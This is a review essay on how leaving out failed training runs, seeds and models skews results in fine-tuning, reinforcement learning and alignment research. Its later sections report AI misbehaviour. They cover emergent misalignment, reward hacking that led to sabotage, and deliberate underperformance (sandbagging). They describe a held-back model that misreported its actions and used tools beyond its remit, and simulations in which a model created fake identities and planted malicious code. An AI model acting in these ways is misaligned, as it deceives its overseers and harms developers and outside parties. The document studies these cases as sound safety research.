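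Shared data can't show how failed runs would change a fit if researchers removed those runs before sharing it. Zhang, Wen and Ma published the 5,130 runs they kept, so readers would have to go back to the original Marin and StepLaw logs to find the ones they removed.

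## Failed runs in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most pretraining failures begin when a falling loss starts to rise. In many failed fine-tuning runs, the model never starts to learn the task. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn the task and score well for a long time before its performance collapses.

A small fine-tuning dataset may allow only a few hundred updates, so a bad start can last for the whole run. In reinforcement learning, the scores are noisy, and a model that gets worse then has to learn from its own worse attempts. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually cost less than pretraining, so researchers can more often afford to repeat a run with many seeds and count the failures.

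### Fine-tuning runs that never learned

The largest early count of failed runs used BERT, a language model from 2018 whose bigger version has 340 million parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four classification tasks. They changed only two random seeds, one for the final layer's starting values and one for the order of the training data. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed, scoring close to what a model would get by always guessing the most common answer. On two of these datasets, the scores formed two peaks, one of which consisted of failed runs. With the worst seeds, a run was more likely to fail than to beat guessing.

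The best runs scored higher than earlier papers had reported for BERT. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, published BERT scores were about 70 percent, and the best of 625 runs reached 77.3. On MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases, BERT's best score of 91.4 beat the 90.9 reported for two newer models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Dodge and colleagues took this as a warning against comparing published scores without knowing how many runs each team had tried.

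They also recommended starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early. With enough computing power for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only the top 11 after 30 percent of training. The other 30 runs would be informatively censored, meaning that their records would end early because their results were weak. The full curves exist for this study because the researchers trained every run to the end and released the data.

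Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, looked for the cause of failed fine-tuning runs. They counted a run as failed if it ended no better than always guessing the most common answer. Many researchers had blamed small datasets, so the team cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained on each with 25 random seeds. With the usual three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When the team trained on the small datasets for as many updates as on the full ones, only one of the 75 runs failed.

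The failed runs had hardly any gradient in the model's lower layers, so those layers barely changed. One reason was a missing piece of the optimizer, Adam. Its standard version multiplies the learning rate at update t by

√(1 − 0.999^t)/(1 − 0.9^t)

which is about 0.15 at the tenth update and approaches 1 later. BERT's original recipe left this factor out, which made the learning rate at the tenth update about 6.5 times as high. On RTE the whole run lasted only about 470 updates. Mosbach and colleagues restored the factor and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares their recipe with the original one and with Mixout, an earlier attempt to make fine-tuning more stable, over 25 seeds each.

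| Recipe | RTE, average | RTE, best | MRPC, average | MRPC, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.9 | 67.5 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| Mixout | 65.3 | 74.4 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | 67.3 | 71.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

Mixout had the best single run on both tasks, but the new recipe had the better average. On RTE, the original recipe's average was below the 53 percent expected from guessing, although its best run reached 67.5 percent.

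The repair supports the argument that failures often come from a flaw in the recipe and so don't show what a model can do. But the team found the flaw by studying failed runs, which a paper reporting only its best seed would have left out. The new recipe makes nearly seven times as many passes over the data, so for a laboratory that needs one good model, the fair comparison is between one run of the new recipe and the best of about seven runs of the original.

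### Reporting the best seeds

Reinforcement-learning researchers have also published averages over selected random seeds. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, wrote that it was "not uncommon" for papers to select the top few trials from several. They trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five, whose averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

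*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one of the papers they name for this practice, also reports a broader test with 50 learning rates and random starting points for each of five games. Almost no runs scored zero at good learning rates, and the paper concludes that its methods don't collapse once they are learning. The test gives readers some information about failures, but the conclusion applies only to learning rates that worked.

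Reporting only the best five of ten runs inflates a method's average score. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the top five average about 0.74σ above the true mean. The difference between two unselected five-run averages has a standard error of only 0.63σ, so selection alone could make a method look better than an identical rival. Selection also hides failures. If each run independently has a 30 percent chance of failing, the top five of ten will include no failures 95 percent of the time.

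Researchers can also select the best moment within a run. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. The published results for one of them, CURL, were based on maximum scores. When the researchers scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result. Scores from the end of training also strongly favored DER, although the published figures had put CURL ahead.

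Peak scores are especially misleading when runs collapse after early success. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a training run on a simulated control task whose smoothed score peaked at 99.0, but whose last ten results averaged −31.9. A second run with the same code and seed, on a different graphics chip, peaked at 168.0 and ended at 157.6. Reporting only the peaks would make the first run look mediocre and hide its collapse.

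Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores. It is less sensitive to a few extreme results than the ordinary mean, but it discards the lowest quarter of scores. On a single task, a method could fail in up to a quarter of its runs without any failure entering the average. If 30 percent of runs failed, failures would make up only a tenth of the scores averaged. They also recommend performance profiles, which can show the share of runs above each score and so keep failures visible.

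### When results form two peaks

An average can mislead even when it includes every run. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds per task. Only about a third of the score distributions were consistent with a normal distribution. In a pendulum swing-up task, 30 percent of the runs with the PPO algorithm failed and formed a second peak near zero. The usual summary range, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't include that peak.

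This happens whenever two tight peaks are unequal. Let a share p of the runs fail with score f, and let the rest succeed with score s. Then

mean = f + (1 − p)(s − f)

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × (s − f)

Suppose a run scores f if it fails, which happens with probability p, and s if it succeeds. A band of one standard deviation either side of the mean lies entirely above f whenever p is below one half, because 1 − p is then greater than √(p(1 − p)). With p = 0.3, the mean is 70 percent of the way from f to s, where there are no runs. The band runs from 24 percent to 116 percent, so it misses the failures and extends beyond the successes. An average over successes alone gives s correctly but leaves out the 30 percent chance of failure, a problem that reporting both p and s avoids.

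With few seeds, researchers may not notice that results have two peaks, one for successful runs and one for failed runs. If 30 percent of runs fail, an experiment with three seeds has a 34 percent chance of showing no failures, and one with five seeds has a 17 percent chance. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found two-peaked results when training small language models to imitate larger ones. It reports every seed, but warns that three to six seeds per setup are too few to establish how often runs collapse.

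When a run partly fails, it can also be hard to tell whether the recipe was bad or the seed was unlucky. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. One run scored 76.2 and omitted the requested answer line in 10 percent of its outputs, while another scored 68.7 and omitted it in 41 percent. The estimated standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Confirming even the paper's largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each recipe, according to its own calculation.

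*MLToolBench* (2026) avoids this problem. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and scored the final checkpoint of all three seeds. On tasks like those in training, the scores ranged only from 68.0 to 69.2. However, each run lasted only 100 updates, and all three started from the same fine-tuned model. Three successes in three runs are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

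Leaving out failures can also be reasonable when the question is how much results vary, because an algorithm that always fails has very consistent scores. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore compared the variation of four algorithms only on the 21 of 48 tasks where all four could succeed. The order of the algorithms stayed the same when they repeated the comparison and excluded, for each algorithm, only the tasks it had failed itself.

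Researchers can't always identify failed runs from the training metrics. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed while their validation loss kept improving. In one comparison, the run with the worst late validation loss had by far the best score on the task. Excluding runs with a high validation loss could have removed the best run and kept the collapsed ones.

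### How ScaleRL predicts longer runs

The most prominent scaling law for reinforcement learning comes from a study in which instability helped decide which runs continued. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how language models improve at math with more training. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the average pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

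R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. The pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A when C equals C_mid, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

The researchers first compared design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices became unstable beyond that. They trained only the stable designs for longer. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested variants of it for 16,000 GPU-hours each. The table shows roughly how long different versions trained before they became unstable.

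| Version | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,500 |
| With an adjusted limit on how far each update can move the model | 5,000 |
| With 32-bit precision in the output layer | 6,000 |
| With CISPO, a different loss function | 7,000 |
| Separate recipe based on GRPO, a widely used algorithm | 6,000 |
| ScaleRL | No breakdown in a run of 100,000 |

Khatri and colleagues link many of the breakdowns to answers that reached the length limit. Training typically became unstable once 10 to 15 percent of answers reached it, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5 percent for more than 90 percent of training.

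The fits also leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass over the training problems. The pass rate rises quickly in this period, and less stable designs often level off too soon or depart from the curve. The exclusion hardly matters for the largest run, where the estimated ceiling was 0.645 whether the fit to the first 50,000 hours began at zero, 1,500 or 5,000. But it leaves little data for the short comparisons, since a fit from 1,500 to 3,500 hours has only about 13 test results from which to estimate A, B and C_mid.

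The predictions for ScaleRL were accurate. Three repeats gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, and the researchers adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 hours also predicted the results up to 45,000.

These tests are less demanding than the hour counts make them seem. According to the published parameters for the largest run, the pass rate had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98 percent by 100,000, so the fit had to predict only about the last twentieth of the improvement. The choice of curve still mattered. A power law fitted to hours 1,500 to 50,000 gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem, but the actual pass rate leveled off near 0.65.

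### What the stable runs can show

Khatri and colleagues conclude that stable recipes follow predictable curves. This is partly true by definition, because the fitted curve can only rise as computing power increases, so a run that collapses can't follow it. But a stable run could still have leveled off above or below its predicted ceiling, and the ScaleRL runs didn't. A recipe modeled on MiniMax's also stayed close to its predicted curve, so the result isn't limited to the researchers' own design.

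Prediction is harder for a laboratory with a new recipe, because it doesn't yet know whether the recipe is stable. The formula has no term for collapse. Someone who fitted it to the GRPO recipe at 5,000 hours would have predicted further improvement, but training became unstable after 6,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the recipes that look healthy at 4,000 hours later collapse to a pass rate of 0.30, while the rest reach a predicted 0.60. The expected pass rate from continuing is then 0.525. The ScaleRL curve estimates only the 0.60. Estimating how often recipes collapse, and how far their pass rates fall, would require continuing a fair sample of recipes, including some that seem likely to fail.

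As in pretraining, the length of a run can determine whether it counts as stable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds at each of eight learning rates. At each of the four higher rates, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch. At the four lower rates, every run remained stable for 500 steps. However, the paper gives estimated collapse times longer than 500 steps for two of those rates, so the runs at those two rates don't show long-term stability.

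The agreement between seeds suggests that some collapses depend mainly on settings. If so, researchers who record the settings could learn which ones to avoid and perhaps predict when a run will fail. The simulated control task is less encouraging, because the same code and seed led to collapse on one chip but not on another.

Selecting for stability can also make a design look worse than it is. In the early ScaleRL comparisons, 32-bit precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. When the researchers removed it from the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, the ceiling hardly changed. The loss function from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had a much lower ceiling than CISPO in the early comparison, but in the finished recipe the difference was within the margin of error. The early estimates probably reflected how unstable each design was in that baseline as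 well as how good it could become. The later tests partly correct for this, because the researchers put rejected choices back into the recipe and trained for about four times as long.

Khatri and colleagues give practical reasons for their approach. Very reliable fits would need hundreds or thousands of test results per run, which would be too expensive to collect for every design. Many of the algorithms also stop improving or get worse long before the largest budgets, leaving no steady curve to fit. Their main aim was to find designs that scale reliably, so a breakdown is a useful result.

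They also disclose the failures in detail. Their appendix gives the limits shown in the table and the suspected causes. They report that training with another loss function, GSPO, diverged partway through "on multiple occasions", although its scores were close to those of CISPO. Restarting from a checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. They looked for a bug and didn't find one, and they recommend CISPO partly because it was more stable. A reader who saw only the finished curves would have missed most of the difference between the two loss functions.

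The GSPO failures suggest that a larger model can be harder to rescue. But with the ScaleRL recipe, Scout hit the length limit less often than the smaller model did, and consistently in less than 2 percent of its answers. The study doesn't provide a failure rate for the unstable designs, because its three repeat runs all used ScaleRL.

### Exclusion rules made after seeing the results

Researchers who decide what counts as a failure after seeing the scores can choose a rule that favors a particular result, even unintentionally. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* acknowledges setting its divergence rule this way, and the study is small enough to check how much the choice mattered. The rule excluded one of 13 training runs, a second attempt at seed 42 with Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers had launched it because of a session limit on their computing service and to use the same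 software versions for every seed. They reported the first attempt instead.

The exact threshold probably made no difference. The excluded run's validation loss reached 4.8 times its best earlier value, far above the rule's limit of 1.5. For the two models with complete records, the highest ratio in any other run was 1.15, so any threshold between 1.15 and 4.8 would have treated these runs the same way. The records for the other two models no longer include their highest ratios.

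Excluding the run at all could have mattered more. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 30.61 over three seeds on the study's main measure of text quality, and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 30.51. If the excluded run had replaced the first attempt and scored 0.3 points lower, the two averages would have been equal. The study already treats the two models as tied, so a small drop wouldn't change its conclusion. Qwen2.5-3B would have needed to score almost five points lower on that seed to fall level with the weakest model, Gemma-2-2B.

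It is safer to set the rule for separating out failed runs before calculating the result of interest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how easily researchers can interpret a model's parameters, did this after three of its eight pretraining runs failed. It separated out the failures by prediction error alone, before measuring how interpretable any of the models were. It also published the results for all eight, because a broken model can look deceptively easy to interpret.

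## What alignment experiments and model releases leave out

Alignment research studies whether a model acts on aims that its developers and users would accept. In this field, evidence often goes missing because of how a model behaved rather than because a run had a high loss. Researchers may discard garbled answers before they score a model, a team may never write up a safety technique that didn't work, and a company may cancel a model that does badly in safety tests. Researchers therefore can't treat the remaining evidence as a random sample.

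### Discarding incoherent answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The rate was considerably lower on a broader set of questions.

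A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence, meaning whether the answer made sense as a reply to the question. Betley and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and discarded answers with a coherence score below 50.

How much this filter removes depends on the model. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built new fine-tuned models because the earlier ones were often incoherent. They found that 67 percent of the earlier models' answers were coherent, and reached 99 percent with their own models, which they trained on data such as bad medical advice. Up to 40 percent of the new models' answers were misaligned. Removing incoherent answers can hardly change that result, but it could change results from the earlier models because it drops a third of their answers.

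An invented example shows how much the coherence threshold could change the misalignment rate. Of 100 answers, 60 score at least 80 for coherence, and 6 of those are misaligned. Another 20 score between 50 and 80, and 8 of those are misaligned. The last 20 score below 50, and the judge gives 10 of them a low alignment score. The misalignment rate is 10 percent with a threshold of 80, 17.5 percent with a threshold of 50, and 24 percent with no threshold. The rate also depends on whether the denominator includes incoherent answers. With a threshold of 50, the 14 coherent, misaligned answers are 17.5 percent of the coherent answers but 14 percent of all answers.

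The filter can be defended on the grounds that incoherent output reflects a loss of ability rather than misalignment. A model that replies with broken sentences or unrelated code isn't pursuing a harmful aim, and a judge's alignment score for such a reply means little. Without a filter, researchers could damage a model until it produced nonsense and then report that they had made it misaligned. The filter is reasonable for the question Betley and colleagues were asking, which was whether narrow training gives a model broadly harmful attitudes.

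Filtering out incoherent answers is more likely to mislead when researchers compare two models, because training can change coherence as well as alignment. Suppose a model gives 80 aligned and 20 misaligned answers, all of them coherent. A safety technique then makes half of the misaligned answers incoherent and changes nothing else. After filtering, 10 of the remaining 90 answers are misaligned, so the rate falls from 20 to 11 percent even though no answer improved. If the technique had instead made 40 of the aligned answers incoherent, the rate would have risen to 33 percent. Reporting the shares of aligned, misaligned and incoherent answers together would show readers what changed.

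### Runs that never learned the behavior

Whole runs can be filtered out in a similar way. Some experiments teach a model an undesirable habit and then test whether the habit leads to worse behavior elsewhere. If the model never picks up the habit, the researchers may treat the run as a failed setup and leave it out.

Work on reward hacking has this two-step structure. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, for instance by making a test pass without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to hack, and its scores on tests of misalignment rose sharply at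 the same point in training. It cooperated with malicious users in some tests and attempted sabotage in others.

The researchers chose the documents and tasks so that the model would have a good chance of learning to hack. The experiment therefore says much more about what follows from hacking than about how often ordinary training leads to it. The overall chance of misalignment is

P(M) = P(H) × P(M | H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(M | not H)

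where M means that a run ends with a misaligned model and H means that the model learned to hack. If 40 percent of runs learned to hack, half of those became misaligned, and 2 percent of the others did, the overall rate would be about 21 percent. A paper that dropped the runs without hacking would report 50 percent. Both numbers are correct answers, but a developer deciding whether a training recipe is safe needs the 21 percent.

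Even the 50 percent figure may not show that hacking causes misalignment. When runs are set up identically except for the seed, those that learn to hack may also differ in some other way that makes misalignment more likely. Comparing all the runs trained on vulnerable tasks with all the runs trained on repaired versions avoids this problem, because researchers assign the tasks. That comparison works only if the runs that failed to learn the hack stay in the data.

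### Findings from one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whoever grades them. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which side it took. Later versions sided more with the grader.

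All the versions share one training history, so testing each of them more thoroughly can't show whether a second run would develop in the same way. Let β be the average change from an early to a late version over many possible runs, and let the change measured in one run be

Δ = β + u + e

where u is that run's own departure from the average and e is the testing error. With more test questions, e shrinks but u stays the same. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the measured change is 10 points, that e has a standard deviation of 1, and that u has a standard deviation of 6. Someone who considers only the testing error would put the change at 10 standard errors from zero. With both sources included, the standard error is √(36 + 1), or about 6.1, and the change is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Four runs with the same average change would bring it to 3.3. A single run gives no estimate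 of the 6.

Differences of that size between runs are plausible, since the Greek reasoning model's scores differed by 7.5 points between two seeds. But repeating a large reinforcement-learning run is far more expensive than repeating a small fine-tuning run, and few outside groups get access to intermediate versions of a commercial model. Requiring several runs would probably have prevented the study.

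A single training run can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. One run is enough to show that training can make a model favor its grader, just as one fine-tuned model was enough to show that training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment. Claims that a safety technique works are usually claims about frequency, so one successful run is much weaker evidence that a technique works than one bad run is that a danger exists.

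### Safety techniques that didn't work

Safety teams sometimes publish failures, although null results are less likely to appear, as in other fields. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported one in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, which researchers hope to interpret one by one. The team tested whether these features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those used to build the detector. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, worked better. The team then gave this line of research lower priority.

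*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from a group that included the UK's AI Security Institute, reports another failure. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. A second team could not reliably identify them. Methods based only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Methods based on the models' internal activity looked more promising but could raise false alarms. Further training on correct examples brought out the hidden abilities, but it could also improve a model that was not deliberately underperforming.

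Both papers describe what the researchers tried, so another team can avoid repeating the work or look for a mistake in it. Both also came out of sizable projects, and the DeepMind team had a change of direction to explain. A researcher who tries a technique for a week, gets nowhere and moves on has less reason to write it up, and such small attempts may well make up most of what goes unreported.

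A failed technique is also harder to interpret than a diverged run. The method may be useless, or the team may have implemented it badly or tested it on too weak a model. Researchers can cite this uncertainty as a reason not to publish, since a premature negative result might discourage others from pursuing a good idea. They should be equally cautious about successes, which may depend on a particular model or a favorable random seed.

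### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies filter entire models when they decide which to release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and one on reporting the actions taken during it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had given misleading accounts of what it had or hadn't done, and had used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment without asking for permission, as relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

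News outlets disagreed about what to call the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a delay, while Gangwar wrote of a cancellation but didn't rule out a later launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. The case therefore resembles a failing pretraining run that engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint. The expensive early stages are kept, but the result of one attempt at the later stages is missing from the sequence of released models.

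OpenAI's launch announcement for the previous model, *GPT-6 Astra*, had called it "our most aligned model" and described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds a broader comparison on more than 54,000 simulated tasks, where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment.

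OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces the main findings of the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

| Model | Outcome | Published alignment results |
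|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released | Went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released in September 2026 | 0% on the same test, and about half as many serious flags in simulated tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back in September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on scope and on reporting its actions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in November 2026 | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles |

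The full table shows that alignment improved, got worse and then recovered within about eleven weeks. If the third row is left out, it shows only a large improvement followed by a plateau. The full history suggests that a new version can be less aligned than the previous one even when its developer is trying to improve alignment, which matters to anyone predicting how the next model will behave.

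OpenAI confirmed the decision and Jain explained it to reporters, but the accounts by Beaumont, Gangwar and Jackson give no scores, so readers can't tell whether the model was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra or much worse. OpenAI collects its system cards on a web page, *Deployment safety*, whose stated purpose includes showing how "deployed models" perform in evaluations. The recent updates listed there include a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Terra's alignment in some detail, with sections on respecting warnings and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so someone comparing versions by their cards would find results for the 6.1 model that OpenAI released but none for the one it held back.

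OpenAI also interrupted training runs that summer and autumn. On August 28 it restarted a large reinforcement-learning run that it had paused for new safety and security requirements, and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In the week before it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, it paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. A pause on every run above some level of capability doesn't single out the worst-behaved models at that level. But if the company later resumes only the runs that look safe, the rest become informatively censored, meaning they are missing because they didn't look safe.

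### Why passing scores are too high

A developer that releases only models with good test results raises the average quality of its released models. It also makes their scores too flattering, because some models pass partly by luck. Suppose that the true safety scores of candidate models follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the test adds an independent error with standard deviation s. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of S = √(τ² + s²). If the developer releases every model that scores above a bar b, the released models' average measured score is

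μ + Sλ, where λ = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) and z = (b − μ)/S

On average, test error accounts for a fraction s²/S² of a measured score's distance above the mean. The released models' average true score is therefore μ + (τ²/S)λ, and their measured scores are too high by an average of (s²/S)λ. The table uses invented values of μ = 80, τ = 4 and s = 3, and higher scores mean safer models.

| Bar | Models released | Average measured score | Average true score |
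|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 80 | 50% | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| 85 | 16% | 87.6 | 84.9 |

Releasing only models that pass a bar of 85 raises the average true score by almost five points. But the released models' measured scores are 2.7 points too high on average, and their average true score is slightly below 85. Testing each released model again with new questions would correct the scores if the errors in the two tests were independent.

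Random error from a limited number of test questions may be small. If 1 percent of 54,000 independent tasks raised a flag, the standard error would be about 0.04 percentage points. Differences between the tests and actual use are a bigger worry, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce them. According to its September 9 change log, OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card soon after launch that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

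Results from the UK's AI Security Institute support that caution. In its simulations, as Jackson reports, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. The same model had a rate of 0 percent on OpenAI's own test of staying within scope. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right, but the direction of the trend among released models depends on which test is used.

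Some models can also recognize that they are being tested. The institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often appeared aware of the simulation. One of its researchers, Robert Kirk, replied that the behavior was still concerning because the model was uncertain and also attacked targets it had described as real. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and he argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that developers are losing ground. If models behave better when they recognize a test, a release rule will favor models that recognize tests well. A second test of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the same models would do well again.

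A release rule can create the appearance of a trend where there is none. Suppose a developer's candidates vary at random around the same average, and it releases a new model only if it scores higher than the last one released. Every release then looks like progress. After four candidates, the developer will have released about two on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08), and the newest release will be expected to score 1.03 standard deviations above the average candidate. OpenAI doesn't appear to follow such a strict rule, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model omitted known obstacles more often than its predecessor. The large gap between 48 and 0 percent is also hard to explain by selection alone.

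### Whether only released models matter

People outside OpenAI use only the models it releases, so a user who wants to know how safe those models are can reasonably ignore the ones it cancelled. On this view, the cancellation is good news because it shows that the check works. Jackson, who is critical of OpenAI, also credits the company for a decision that was likely to hurt it commercially.

However, a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. Developers run new models internally, often as agents with access to tools and the internet. Jackson points to repeated incidents in which OpenAI's agents targeted outside organizations, and links them to the company's failure to secure its models internally. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that development had to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company,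 or when we ship it".

By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, OpenAI had moved part of the check earlier by requiring that model and similar ones to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone used them internally. This should reduce the risk from unreleased models. It also adds a point at which a model can be stopped without outsiders knowing, and a model stopped there is less likely to have a name, a planned launch date or a newspaper report about its cancellation.

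One cancellation shows that OpenAI's check can catch a bad model, but not how many bad models it misses. Suppose a third of candidate models are unsafe and the check never stops a safe one. If it catches 70 percent of the unsafe models, about 13 percent of released models will be unsafe. If it catches only 30 percent, about 26 percent will be. The public would see cancellations in either case. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to look for serious problems in models that passed, as the AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra.

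The cancelled model is also relevant to whether OpenAI's training methods reliably produce aligned models. Of the three versions of Astra from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, one fell short of the company's own standard. Even if the versions are treated as independent, that is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, and OpenAI may have rejected other candidates without announcing them. Counting only the released versions would give a failure rate of zero at this stage, because a model that failed would not have been released.

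Jackson mainly objects to a private company making this decision by itself. OpenAI has strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market, and its competitors might not hold back a model with similar results. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. This could also affect the evidence, since an outside assessor would see the results of models that failed.

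### Evidence that only a reviewer saw

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, could compare a company's public evidence with part of what the company had withheld. In October 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

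Anthropic left some examples out of the public report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons for such omissions, because a detailed account of what a monitoring system missed might help someone evade it. But this omission made the safeguards look better than they were, and readers of the public report couldn't correct for it. METR kept its overall risk estimate only because the estimate didn't depend much on the monitoring. For more capable models, a claim of low risk would have to rely more on safeguards, so withheld examples could change the conclusion.

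## Statistical corrections when the failed runs were logged

METR could judge how much Anthropic's withheld examples mattered because it had seen them. A laboratory that kept its logs can likewise examine its own failed runs, but it doesn't know how they would have ended. Statisticians have several ways to allow for missing results like these, and each assumes something about why the results are missing.

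Most of these methods estimate the result a run would have had if it had finished. A diverged run may have no such result, so a corrected average cannot replace the failure rate.

The methods near the bottom of this table assume less and usually give less precise answers.

| Method | What the log must contain | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tobit regression | The limit at which each run stopped | Normally distributed errors |
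| Heckman's two-step method | Something that affects whether a run finishes but not its result | Normally distributed errors for both survival and results |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Everything that links failure to the result | Some chance of finishing at every setting |
| Survival models | When each run ended, and why | Runs stopped for other reasons had the usual risk of failure |
| Joint models | The loss curve up to the end of each run | A correct model of how the curve affects the risk of ending |
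| Worst-case bounds | The number of launches | Results within a known range |
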